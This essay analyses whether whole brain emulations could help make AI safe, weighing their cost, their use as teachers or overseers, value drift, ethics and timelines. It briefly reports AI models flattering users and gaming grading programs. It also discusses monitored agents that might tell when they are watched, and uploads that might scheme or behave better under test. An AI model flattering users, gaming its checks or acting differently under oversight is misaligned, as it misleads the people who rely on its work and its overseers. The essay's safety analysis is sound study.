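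In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes replacing some of the human ratings and written reasoning used to train large AI models with brain scans. He argues that brain activity contains information that never appears in what people write or do. Donoso works for a neurotechnology company, and his paper includes no experiments.

If any version of this works on a large scale, it will make AI better or cheaper, so emulations would have to cost less to compete with it.

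### Why purpose-built AI will probably stay cheaper

The strongest reason to expect AI to stay cheaper is that its designers have more freedom. An emulation has to do its job and also behave as a particular brain would. The cheapest possible system that meets both requirements can't cost less than the cheapest possible one that only does the job. AI developers can therefore use any method that makes emulations cheaper, and they can leave out whatever the job doesn't need.

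The extra requirement is probably expensive, because evolution adapted brains to living tissue. Brains store memories in the same synapses that do the computing, whereas digital computers keep most of their memory apart from their processors. An H100 chip is also about 15 times faster at dense matrix arithmetic than at the general-purpose arithmetic that a brain model needs, and AI developers chose their designs partly to suit such chips. Brains also use much of their computation to run a body, which is of little use in an emulation that does accounting.

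This argument is about the cheapest AI that could exist, but people may not know how to build it. If progress stopped before AI could do some kinds of work, emulations would have no AI competitors there, and their builders could copy an ability without understanding it. Emulations would still have to compete with people at $200 an hour. Humans would also have to do more of the scanning and proofreading, so emulations would cost more to create.

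A lasting ban on AGI that allowed emulations could remove the competition in the same way. Regulators would then have to decide how far a company could prune and distil an emulation before it counted as AI. A strict rule would keep emulations expensive, but a loose one would let companies get around the ban.

Some work might also require a human mind by definition, such as experiments on human psychology or roles that the law reserves for people, but living humans could do most of it for far less. The exceptions are jobs that need a particular person who is dead or can't be in enough places at once. A buyer who wanted that person's judgement to guide AI might pay $40,000 an hour for an emulation, but very few employers would.

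## The case for paying for costly uploads to shape AI behaviour

Cannell's second argument is that a few costly uploads could be worth buying so that AGI behaves well and doesn't inherit people's faults. This argument doesn't depend on uploads being cheap, because a buyer would want an upload for its character and wouldn't much mind that an hour of its labour costs 200 times as much as a professional's.

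The published summary doesn't explain how this would work or which human influences uploads would help to avoid. They could be faults that an AI picks up from human writing, or the aims of people who would misuse it. According to his biographical note for the talk, Cannell wants to build "altruistic universal learning machines". In his 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he proposed improving on the brain's own mechanisms of empathy, altruism and love, and testing the resulting AI in sealed simulations. He may have thought that uploads would supply the original mechanisms to improve on, but this is a guess, because the essay's opening summary doesn't mention uploads.

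A reconstruction of the argument needs five claims:

1. An upload keeps the values and judgement of the person it copies.
2. Those values and that judgement can reach an AI.
3. Builders can leave out the person's bad traits.
4. No cheaper source of values and judgement would do as well.
5. Buyers pay the cost once, and it is small compared with what it protects.

### Four ways an upload could influence AI

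AI companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. An upload could make these comparisons or demonstrate how to handle a hard case. Foresight Institute lists new feedback of this kind among the possible benefits of emulation for AI safety.

Using an upload to teach an AI would be expensive. If a comparison takes a person one minute, it would cost $667 from an upload that costs $40,000 an hour to run, or $133 if the upload runs five times faster than a person at the same hourly cost. An expert paid $200 an hour would charge $3.33. A million comparisons would cost $133–667 million from the upload and $3.3 million from the expert.

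The computer running an upload can also record every spike, so an AI could learn from the upload's brain activity as well as its answers. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one participant thought imitating neural activity would be a little better than imitating words, because neural activity reveals more about what produces the behaviour. The participant warned that the AI could still go wrong in situations unlike those it had trained on.

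An upload could instead serve as a working example of human values for others to study. A reader's review of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, a 2023 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, suggests that an AI might infer human values from studying an emulation. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival.) Experimenters could ask a thousand fresh copies the same question, changing one detail each time, without any copy remembering the other versions, which is impossible with a living person. At ten minutes per copy and normal speed, the experiment would cost about $6.7 million.

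An upload acting as an overseer would review what AI systems do, approve or block their plans, and perhaps do safety research itself. The participants in the uploading dialogue were mainly interested in this use, and compared it with OpenAI's former plan to automate research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. An upload would do the same job, but its good intentions might be better guaranteed than a language model's.

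The most ambitious idea is to enhance the upload until it becomes a superintelligence. At a workshop described in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024), one group hoped that emulation could produce superhuman minds that are "aligned by default". Byrnes mentions keeping a person's innate drives while adding far more cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, though he isn't sure this is possible, wise or safe. At an event summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, worried that there might be very capable uploads that aren't quite human, and that giving up some humanity might bring an advantage.

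Enhancement fits Cannell's summary least well, because an enhanced upload would start with all the faults of the person it was copied from. Cannell said that AGI would do the work without inheriting those faults, which suggests that he had a separate AI in mind.

### Would an upload keep its original's values?

Byrnes argues that people would know roughly what they were getting with an upload. A kind, fairly clever person should become a kind, fairly clever upload, whereas an AGI might have alien motives and unknown abilities. A participant in the uploading dialogue added that when human minds go wrong, their failures are usually "human, all too human", so other people know the signs. This participant admitted that builders might end up with a "humanish" system, which acts like a person but works differently inside. Builders could check by testing whether its responses have the same causes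 as in a living brain.

This argument is good if the upload is faithful, but a slightly unfaithful one might be hard to recognise. Common antidepressants and sedatives such as Valium each act mainly on one kind of protein, yet the antidepressants change how people process emotions and the sedatives impair memory. By contrast, people who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still talk and reason. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might therefore speak fluently and remember its childhood but have a different conscience from the person who was scanned.

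Byrnes warns that if builders understand the cortex before the rest of the brain, they might make an upload that is as clever as the original person but lacks whatever made that person safe. He thinks that morality and friendship grow out of innate drives, which come largely from the hypothalamus and brainstem, two old structures deep in the brain. The researchers most interested in algorithms mainly study other regions, especially the cortex. Byrnes tentatively suggests running such an upload for about a minute, before it becomes deranged, and asking it what feels wrong.

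Builders could also test an upload's character before relying on it. To be 95% confident that it behaves badly in fewer than one situation in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 varied tests without a failure, since

0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

If each test took an hour at normal speed, this would cost $120 million, which is affordable. But no test could show how the upload would behave with real power over the world's AI systems. It might also guess that it was being tested and behave better than usual, as most people would.

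A perfect copy could still change later. Rao describes a talk by Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford, who argued that a successful emulation would start with human values, so nobody would have to specify them. She then used evolutionary theory to explore how those values might drift, because the kinds of upload copied most often would become the most common.

The effect can be quick. Suppose that one upload in a hundred is unusually willing to be copied, and that uploads of this kind leave 10% more copies than the others in each round of copying. After n rounds, the ratio of willing uploads to the rest is

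(1 ÷ 99) × 1.1ⁿ

which passes 1 after 49 rounds. If companies made new copies every week, the willing ones would be a majority in less than a year, even if no individual upload ever changed its mind.

Few buyers could afford a large population of uploads at $350 million a year each, which would limit this kind of drift at first. Avramidou also pointed out that people can shape the uploads' environment to reward cooperation with humans.

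Builders could prevent drift altogether by returning the upload to its saved state after every task, or by using a frozen emulation that can't learn. The dialogue compares such an upload with H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories after brain surgery. This limitation might be acceptable in a teacher or a reference, since each question can stand alone. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* concedes that an emulation without learning might be useful and fairly easy to make. But an overseer has to remember what an AI did last month, so the overseer must be able to learn and can therefore change.

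### Choosing the person

The first person to be uploaded might gain enormous influence. At the event that Wiley describes, Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, asked what would happen if the only upload were a bad actor. Choosing the wrong person to upload would be worse than an ordinary bad appointment, because the upload could be copied a million times and every copy would have the same faults.

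The choice of whom to upload is also limited, because scanning destroys the brain. The most trusted people usually have families and work, and few would agree to die for the project. Candidates would mostly be people who were dying, people in cryonic storage who had given permission, and unusually keen volunteers. The volunteers might be admirable, but someone eager to become the model for the world's AI may not be the right person to choose.

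A panel of different people would be safer than one person. Suppose 11 people each misjudge a question 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Eleven copies of one person, asked in the same way, will tend to make the same mistake, so their vote will be wrong nearly 10% of the time.

Real people share many prejudices, so a panel would do worse than 0.03%, and it would also cost more. Even if fast microscopes work, scanning ten more brains might add $7–14 billion, plus the cost of building ten more models.

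A panel of uploads also raises the question of who should be on it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spoke at the same event, preferred that the public as a whole guide AI, rather than a small group of wise people. Wiley doubted this, because crowds can turn into mobs and majorities can mistreat minorities. The panel would in practice be a small group, so its members would need some public mandate as well as good character.

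*How much would it cost and how useful would an upload be?* argues that uploads powerful enough to matter would need a committee and a series of checks to stop any one of them from becoming a dictator. It objects that if developers can build checks that reliably control such minds, they could use the same checks on ordinary AI and would not need uploads. This seems partly right. Checks can be looser for trustworthy people, which is why the choice of person matters so much, but the uploads would have to be at least as trustworthy as the AI they replaced.

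### Leaving out the bad traits

Removing a person's faults conflicts with copying the person faithfully. The reason to trust an upload is that it works like someone whose behaviour people already know. Once builders edit it, they have a new kind of mind with no track record.

Good and bad traits may not be separate in the brain. The temper that makes someone hard to live with may also make them object to injustice, and vanity can make people do careful work. Nobody yet knows which synapses produce these traits, so someone editing an upload would have to change something, watch the upload for months, and try again on another copy.

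Filtering what passes to the AI is easier. If the upload is only a teacher, developers can keep the answers it gives when well rested and discard those it gives when tired or angry. They could also let it review its answers and withdraw any it regrets, much as people disapprove of their own jealousy or laziness.

But developers have to decide which of the upload's answers to keep, and if they could recognise the right answer in every case, they wouldn't need the upload. Filtering makes sense only because recognising a selfish answer is often easier than producing a wise one. It will work worst where good people disagree, and it will miss faults that the upload and the developers share.

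### Cheaper sources of human values

The most obvious alternative to consulting an upload is consulting a living person. At present estimates the living person is cheaper, since an hour of an upload's thought costs $8,000 to $40,000. These estimates contradict the argument of some supporters, who call uploads "digital people", that running uploads fast and in many copies would make it cheaper to keep a human involved in every important decision an AI makes. Uploading a wise adviser also normally means losing the living one.

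Models trained on human text are cheaper still, and they contain a lot of information about what people value, but they don't always act on it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some models given programming tasks have also learned to get high scores without solving the problem, by exploiting flaws in the program that grades their work.

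These failures show that training doesn't reliably produce good behaviour, but they don't show that AI developers need better information about human values. An ordinary chatbot can already explain what is wrong with flattery and cheating. An AI trained to satisfy an upload could similarly learn to do so while ignoring what the upload cared about, so using an upload as a teacher or reference would leave much of the problem unsolved. The failures are a better argument for more oversight, which living people can also provide, or for enhancing an upload, which avoids having to transfer human values to an AI.

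*Alignment as uploading with more steps* uses uploads to show that alignment is possible in principle. A faster copy of a person would be more capable than that person and could still want the same things, so a greater intelligence can be aligned with a lesser one. But developers can learn from this argument without building an upload. The essay also proposes training an AI to imitate a human. The main obstacle it identifies is making sure the AI has to predict only the person, and not the world around them as well.

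Others would use parts of the brain without running an emulation. *WBE and DRL* proposes training AI on recordings of living people's brains, which is cheaper but has had modest results so far. Byrnes expects connectomes to be most useful for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of specialised circuits. A connectome of the cortex would mostly record what one person had learned. According to Rao, Andrew Payne of E11 Bio also wants to study the circuits behind social instincts. The hypothalamus and brainstem together make up roughly 3% of the brain. If scanning costs scale with volume, mapping them would cost about $120 million to $3 billion, compared with $4 billion to $100 billion for the whole brain. Researchers would still have to interpret the circuits and build something similar into an AI, but they wouldn't need anyone's complete mind.

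Uploads have some advantages that no cheaper source can match. Unlike a living person, an upload could answer the same question a thousand times with no memory of its earlier answers, or think five times faster in an emergency. These are good reasons to want an upload, though it isn't clear that AI safety depends on either ability.

### A few slow uploads and many fast AIs

Epoch AI's estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier agents at once gives an idea of an overseer's workload. Ten uploads running at five times normal speed would provide 50 hours of attention every hour, or 3,000 minutes. If it takes one minute to review an hour of an agent's work, they could review

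3,000 ÷ 33 million ≈ 1 in 11,000

hours of that work, or about 1 in 57,000 with 171 million agents. Random checks at this rate would still catch a common fault quickly. They would probably miss something that a few agents did once, particularly if the agents could tell when an upload was watching.

Uploads wouldn't have to read everything themselves, because developers could train a model to predict their verdicts and use it to check all the agents. The uploads would correct the model's mistakes. AI companies already extend human feedback in a similar way. The uploads' influence would then depend on how well the model had learned their judgement, so the transfer problem would return.

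The uploads could also work like a constitutional court, which hears few cases but sets rules for many. This is a more realistic job for ten slow minds, and the expense would be easier to justify because each decision would affect millions of agents. But a court doesn't need to think at five times human speed, so ten living judges could do the job for about $2,000 an hour in total, compared with $400,000 for the uploads.

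Tallinn was sceptical about using emulation to keep up with AI. According to Wiley, he compared it to trying to help horses compete with cars. But an overseer doesn't have to be as fast as the systems it oversees, provided that it can stop them. The uploads would need the authority to do that in practice, and the AI systems would have to pause and wait for them. A company competing with rivals would be tempted to shorten the wait.

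### How large a risk would justify the cost

$10 billion is a small sum for the AI industry, about 1.4% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026. If the fixed costs of emulation came to $5 billion, the other $5 billion would pay to run one upload at normal speed for 125,000 hours, or about 14 years.

Whether this is a good investment depends on how much it reduces the risk. If uploads cost C and lower the chance of losing something worth V by an amount p, they are worth buying on this simple test when

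p · V > C

The world economy produces about $115 trillion a year. The table uses one year's output as V, which is far too low if the danger is human extinction.

| Cost of the uploads | Share of the four companies' 2026 investment | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.4% | 1 in 11,500 |
| $200 billion | 27% | 1 in 575 |
| $1.1 trillion | 150% | 1 in 105 |

Uploads could justify even the highest cost if they reduced the risk by one percentage point, after allowing for the chance that the project fails. If there is only a one in ten chance that the copy is faithful, the person is well chosen and the AI is responsive to them, a successful project would have to reduce the risk by ten times the amount shown in the table.

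The test is also too easy, because almost any plausible safety project would pass it. At $200 an hour, $10 billion would pay for 25,000 years of full-time work by living experts. To justify their cost, uploads have to reduce the risk by more than those experts would.

Buyers would also have to pay more than once. A teacher's recorded lessons could be reused, but new AI systems would meet situations the lessons didn't cover. A panel of ten overseers would cost $3.5 billion a year to run for as long as the AI systems needed them.

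### What people would owe to an upload

At the 2023 workshop, Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, treated emulations as a clear case for moral concern. He thought it generally hard to say which AI systems can suffer, but that emulations share so much with humans that people can reasonably consider them conscious and give weight to their interests. Not everyone agrees that a computer can be conscious. But the argument for trusting uploads assumes that a copy is enough like its original to have the same conscience, and if that is true, it is hard to be confident that the copy feels nothing.

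A successful upload would come after many failures. The ethical problems Foresight Institute mentions include failed uploads, the mistreatment of conscious ones, and security breaches that expose an upload's private thoughts. Some early versions might be confused, terrified or in pain, and unable to say so. Byrnes's one-minute interview with a deranged upload might be the kindest way to find the fault, but the upload would still suffer during it. Most of the thousand copies in the ten-minute experiment might be comfortable, but the experimenters would have to delete or store every copy afterwards.

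Consent only partly solves this. The original can agree to the scan and to particular experiments, but each copy has its own future and may see things differently. If copies can refuse to work, the teacher or overseer may resign, and if they can't, they are forced labourers whose loyalty is doubtful. Treating them decently is also partly a safety measure, because, as *Alignment as uploading with more steps* notes, an emulation might plausibly scheme against its original if the original treated it badly, for example by making it work constantly.

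If an upload has a right to go on living at normal speed, someone has to provide $350 million a year indefinitely. At a 3% return, that would take an endowment of nearly $12 billion for each upload, more than the whole $10 billion budget. Running the upload more slowly would cost less. Storing its 3.5 petabytes at $20 per terabyte a month would cost only $840,000 a year, but an upload that never runs again may be no better off than a dead person.

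Stealing an upload could be worse than deleting it, because the thief could torture the copy or put it to work without anyone knowing. An upload's 3.5 petabytes would fit on about 120 large hard drives, but running it would currently take tens of thousands of chips, which rules out nearly everyone except governments and large companies. Most of that protection would disappear if uploads became cheap enough to compete with human workers.

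## Whether money spent now could produce uploads in time

Uploads can help shape the first AGI only if they exist by the time it arrives or very soon after, which looks unlikely. Recent forecasts put the first human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, while AGI may be only five to ten years away. Spending $100 million on emulation research today might bring uploads forward by about nine days.

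### Forecasts of the first human emulation

Schons expects researchers to emulate small animals first, then mice, then people. He calls his dates and budgets optimistic, and each step depends on the success of the one before.

| First convincing emulation | Date | Cost | How far off it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish (under a million neurons) | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | Not given |
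| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

With those delays, the first human emulation would arrive between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. It would be a generic brain, so emulating a particular trusted person would presumably take longer.

Schons considered whether AI progress makes these dates too cautious. He expects AI to speed up some stages enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry determines how long tissue takes to prepare, and much of the necessary skill is practical knowledge that takes years in a laboratory to build up. If computing and analysis took up 12 years of a 20-year project, and AI made them instantaneous, the project would still take eight years.

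Older forecasts gave somewhat later dates. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, described emulation as far outside the capabilities of the time. Sandberg's model ran the same calculation many times with randomly varied assumptions to produce a spread of possible dates. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives the median as 2064, close to Schons's date plus 20 years.

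Even these dates may be too early for emulations to do useful work. Expert forecasts generally refer to simulating a human brain for a few seconds, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo. According to the memo, spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as the AI industry does, would bring the dates forward, but such spending is unlikely before AGI.

### Dalrymple's plan

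David Dalrymple (davidad) presented a much faster plan at the 2023 workshop. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding".

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* describes a plan that would begin with organoids, small pieces of living human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. These can be thin enough for a microscope to record all the neurons as they fire. Researchers would then preserve and scan the same organoids, and train a machine-learning system to predict the recorded activity from the scans. Finally, they would scan a whole human brain and use the trained system to turn the scan into equations that a computer can run, without having to record every neuron in a living person.

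Dalrymple estimated the cost of the microscopes during the dialogue, assuming an 11-fold expansion of the tissue in each direction and a ten-year deadline:

1,400 cm³ × 11³ ≈ 1.9 m³ of gel

1.9 m³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ m³ per second = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds

1.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 3 × 10⁸ seconds in ten years ≈ 600,000 microscopes

At $200,000 each, the microscopes would cost $120 billion. The dialogue mentions 15 years and about $500 billion for the whole project. The faster microscopes described earlier would reduce the work from six million microscope-years to 16,000, if engineers can make their images sharp enough.

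X-rays would be cheaper still. Dalrymple calculated that 300 synchrotron beamlines could do the job in ten years for $3 billion if further research made them ten times faster. But X-rays can't distinguish many molecular labels, and he thought an upload would need measurements of dozens of membrane proteins. The X-ray plan therefore works only if the size and shape of a synapse reveal which proteins it contains. To find out, researchers would have to label the proteins in samples from every brain area, so they would need a good labelling method anyway.

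Dalrymple thought labelling was the most likely obstacle, and estimated about a 70% chance that membrane proteins would block the plan. One possible solution is to join several dyes into a single tag, so that a few colours could identify many proteins, but he wasn't sure the chemistry would work.

Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that small pieces of tissue would reveal everything important. Some processes may operate across the whole brain, and an organoid wouldn't receive the signals they send. She also pointed out that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, can influence signalling and learning. Dalrymple estimated about a 30% chance that glia would be an obstacle.

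Another participant worried that when a simulation disagreed with the living tissue, researchers might not know whether the mistake was in the experiment, the scan or the software, or whether the model lacked some biological process. They might keep adjusting the parameters until a bad model happened to fit. Sandberg suggested a partial check in which researchers would convert an artificial network whose computation they already know into realistic neurons, simulate a scan of it, and see whether their software could recover the original. This would test the software but couldn't reveal a biological process missing from both the converted network and the model.

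Given $1 billion, Dalrymple would have started by funding teams to work on protein labels, organoids, a dedicated X-ray beamline and robotic assembly lines for microscopes. He would also have paid to finish the worm emulation. But in a comment on the dialogue he wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He didn't think uploading would save the world even if that problem were solved, which was partly why he had stopped pursuing it.

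### How long an upload would take after AGI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how long the physical work would take if AGI came first and a superintelligence did everything else.

| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons act and learn | 3–12 months | Laboratory neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers need at least two batches |
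| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each test means scanning a mouse brain, running the emulation and checking its behaviour |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

These steps add up to 7–20 months. Most of them have to happen in order, because a mouse emulation needs the rules, and nobody should destroy a human brain until the method has worked on a mouse. With a little overlap, the memo's minimum estimate is about six months, assuming simulations replace most of the experiments, everything works the first time, and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. More than a year is more realistic, according to the memo.

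Checking an emulation's long-term behaviour could add to the time needed, since a six-month test takes more than five weeks even if the emulation runs at five times normal speed. Careful builders might also want to emulate a monkey first.

A superintelligence might find a faster way to scan, but the memo presents this as doubtful. Magnetic resonance imaging of living brains can resolve details down to about 100 micrometres, thousands of times coarser than the roughly 15 nanometres needed for synapses. Two-photon laser microscopes can resolve one micrometre, but only to a depth of about a millimetre. Any method would also have to get petabytes of information out of the brain without damaging it. These are good reasons to doubt the known methods, but they don't rule out one that nobody has thought of.

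A lot could change in six months or a year after AGI. If AI systems keep improving at close to their recent rate, people would have made the most important decisions about them before the first upload could advise anyone. If the first AGI is only about as capable as human researchers, uploads would take longer than the table suggests, because the estimates assume superintelligent help.

Doing the slow work in advance would help less than one might expect. Functionalization is the main bottleneck after AGI, and according to the memo, it needs AI that is already close to AGI. A mouse connectome made today would be useful later only if it recorded the right molecules, and nobody can check that without a working model. Stockpiling microscopes would save little time, because factories could build them while the laboratory neurons matured.

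### Who pays for the research now

According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, spending specifically on brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. A $1 billion donation would be 10 to 50 times the annual total, but the field couldn't absorb it quickly, because laboratories take years to set up and staff. In the memo's forecast, the donation would have essentially no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

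Larger sums go to related research. The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, according to *Digital minds in 2025*. The programme will study how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour, which might help emulation but isn't an attempt to emulate a brain. The NIH funds mouse connectomics. The Foresight Institute supports emulation more directly, through fellowships, prizes and grants, according to *Neurons to Networks*, Devcon's summary of a conference talk.

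Some of this research has aims other than making AI safer. Schons became interested in emulation mainly as a way to limit the risks of AI, but he is now less sure that it would help, given how quickly AI is developing. He expects much of emulation's value to come from science and medicine, where researchers could try some experiments on a model before using animals or patients. Those benefits don't depend on emulation arriving before AGI, and neither does Carboncopies' argument for emulation research as a hedge in case AI progress stalls.

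### What $100 million would achieve

The memo estimates how much time the whole field's work before AGI would save after AGI arrives, then credits extra funding with its share of that time. If AGI is five years away, the memo assumes that others will spend $250 million and that all the work together will save one month. An extra $100 million would be about 30% of total spending, so the memo credits it with 0.3 months, or about nine days. The result is similar if AGI is three or ten years away, but it falls to 0.1 months at 20 years because other funders would spend so much more.

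The memo doesn't see how uploads could matter if AI development continues freely, so it considers only a world with a global pause on AI. Suppose the pause has the same chance h of collapsing each month. The chance that it lasts at least t months is then e^(−ht). If builders need T months to make an upload with the extra funding, and T + Δ months without it, the funding matters only if the pause collapses between those two dates. The chance of that is

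V = e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T + Δ)) ≈ hΔ · e^(−hT)

The approximation works because Δ is short. V is largest where its derivative with respect to h is zero:

Δ · e^(−hT) · (1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T

Substituting this value gives the maximum:

V = Δ/(eT) = 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

So even in the best case, when the pause lasts 12 months on average and an upload takes 12 months to build, nine days make a difference less than 1% of the time. A much less stable pause will probably collapse before any upload is ready, and a much more stable one will last long enough for the uploads to be ready anyway.

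| Average length of the pause | Chance that 0.3 months makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

The memo uses 0.3%, since a real pause is unlikely to have the ideal length. Its other inputs are guesses too:

- a 10% chance that uploads would make AI safer in a way that nothing cheaper could
- a 10% chance that, if so, world politics would allow a pause
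- a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of existential catastrophe if uploads arrive before the pause collapses

Multiplying these together gives

0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

for $100 million. That is three chances in a million, and equals 0.3 hundredths of a percentage point per $1 billion.

The next table shows the results of changing two of the guesses tenfold in either direction: the number of months saved, and the combined chance (1% in the memo) that uploads are useful and a pause happens. The results are in hundredths of a percentage point per $1 billion.

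| Months saved by $100 million | Combined chance 0.1% | Combined chance 1% | Combined chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |

The answer varies ten-thousandfold, and both guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The memo concludes that $100 million is probably not worth spending, but that $10 million might be, because it would buy 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion. That figure assumes that $10 million would save 0.15 months, half of what $100 million would save. If the saving were instead proportional to the donor's share of total spending, as in the $100 million estimate, it would be about 0.04 months, and the return would be about 0.004 percentage points per $1 billion, hardly better than for $100 million. The first $10 million would have to go to unusually good projects to do much better.

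Spending $1 billion to reduce the risk of losing a year's world output by even three in 100,000 would pass the simple test in the previous section, because that reduction is worth about $3.5 billion. But almost any plausible safety project would pass that test.

The estimate also assumes that AI is advanced enough to do most of the work when the pause begins. A pause that began before AGI could make early funding more valuable, because no AI would come along to redo the research. Suppose that uploads would then take 20 years, and that $100 million now would save a whole year. The maximum chance of making a difference would be

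12 ÷ (2.718 × 240) ≈ 1.8%

which is twice the memo's maximum. To reach it, though, the pause would have to last 20 years on average, and a treaty that stable seems even less likely than a short one.

### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

Research on emulation could also do harm by helping AI developers. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that a complete human emulation would be very good for humanity but a partial one would be dangerous. Its author thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be bad, and that a research programme is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

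A partial emulation in this sense is anything that copies part of what makes human brains powerful, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. Some parts are much easier to study than others, so researchers will probably understand some of the brain's useful methods long before they can copy a whole person. An AI company could use those methods straight away without copying the rest of the brain, even if the rest is what would make the system behave like a decent human being.

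Using machine learning to fill the gaps makes this worse. Suppose researchers can copy how a brain responds over 30 seconds but don't know how it learns. They could train an artificial learning rule until the model performs well. The result might be very capable and seem human at first, but become steadily less human as it learned. It would also show AI developers how to combine brain data with their own methods. A secret project might avoid this, but the author doubts that it could complete such a large task without leaks.

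The argument is persuasive about a successful research programme. It is weaker about a modest donation, because AI has advanced very quickly with little help from neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. Its central case assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends in a year on the relevant neuroscience:

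3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The memo's main text puts annual spending on basic neuroscience lower, at about $0.5 billion. With that figure, the answer would be about two days.

By the memo's figures, a $100 million donation reduces existential risk by 0.0003 percentage points. If the one-day speedup to AGI increases the risk by more than that, the donation does more harm than good. At that rate, a year's speedup would add about 0.1 percentage points. So anyone who thinks an extra year to prepare for AGI would reduce the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points should expect the donation to be harmful on balance, unless it funds work that helps AI developers much less than average.

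Steven Byrnes mostly agrees with the case against emulation research, but he makes an exception for whole-brain connectomics in his comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*. He thinks the danger is that researchers will discover the cortex's learning algorithm, because AI developers could learn from it how a brain works out things it has never been taught. He believes that this algorithm is fairly uniform across the cortex, and that small laboratory studies have already measured most of what a map of the wiring could reveal about it. In his view, the rest of a complete map would be stored knowledge, which language models already have plenty of.

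He hopes a connectome will help researchers understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, the main source of the innate drives. By his count, these regions contain a few thousand groups of neurons, and researchers carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate, the work would take centuries, but a connectome could show which groups to study first. He expects this work to speed up AI developers very little, because they can build powerful systems without understanding these drives.

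The essay's author accepts that a project limited to connectomics would not by itself produce an emulation, and is unsure whether it would help AI developers. But many people have claimed that their research would do a lot for safety and very little for AI capabilities, and the author thinks the results have been bad. Funders often couldn't tell which claims were right, so the author would need strong evidence before trusting another one. Byrnes replied that this is a reason to examine such claims sceptically, not to reject them all. The author mainly wants to delay AGI, so even a small acceleration counts heavily against a project, whereas Byrnes expects AGI to arrive eventually whatever anyone does, and would accept a small risk of bringing it forward for a good chance of learning how to make it safe.
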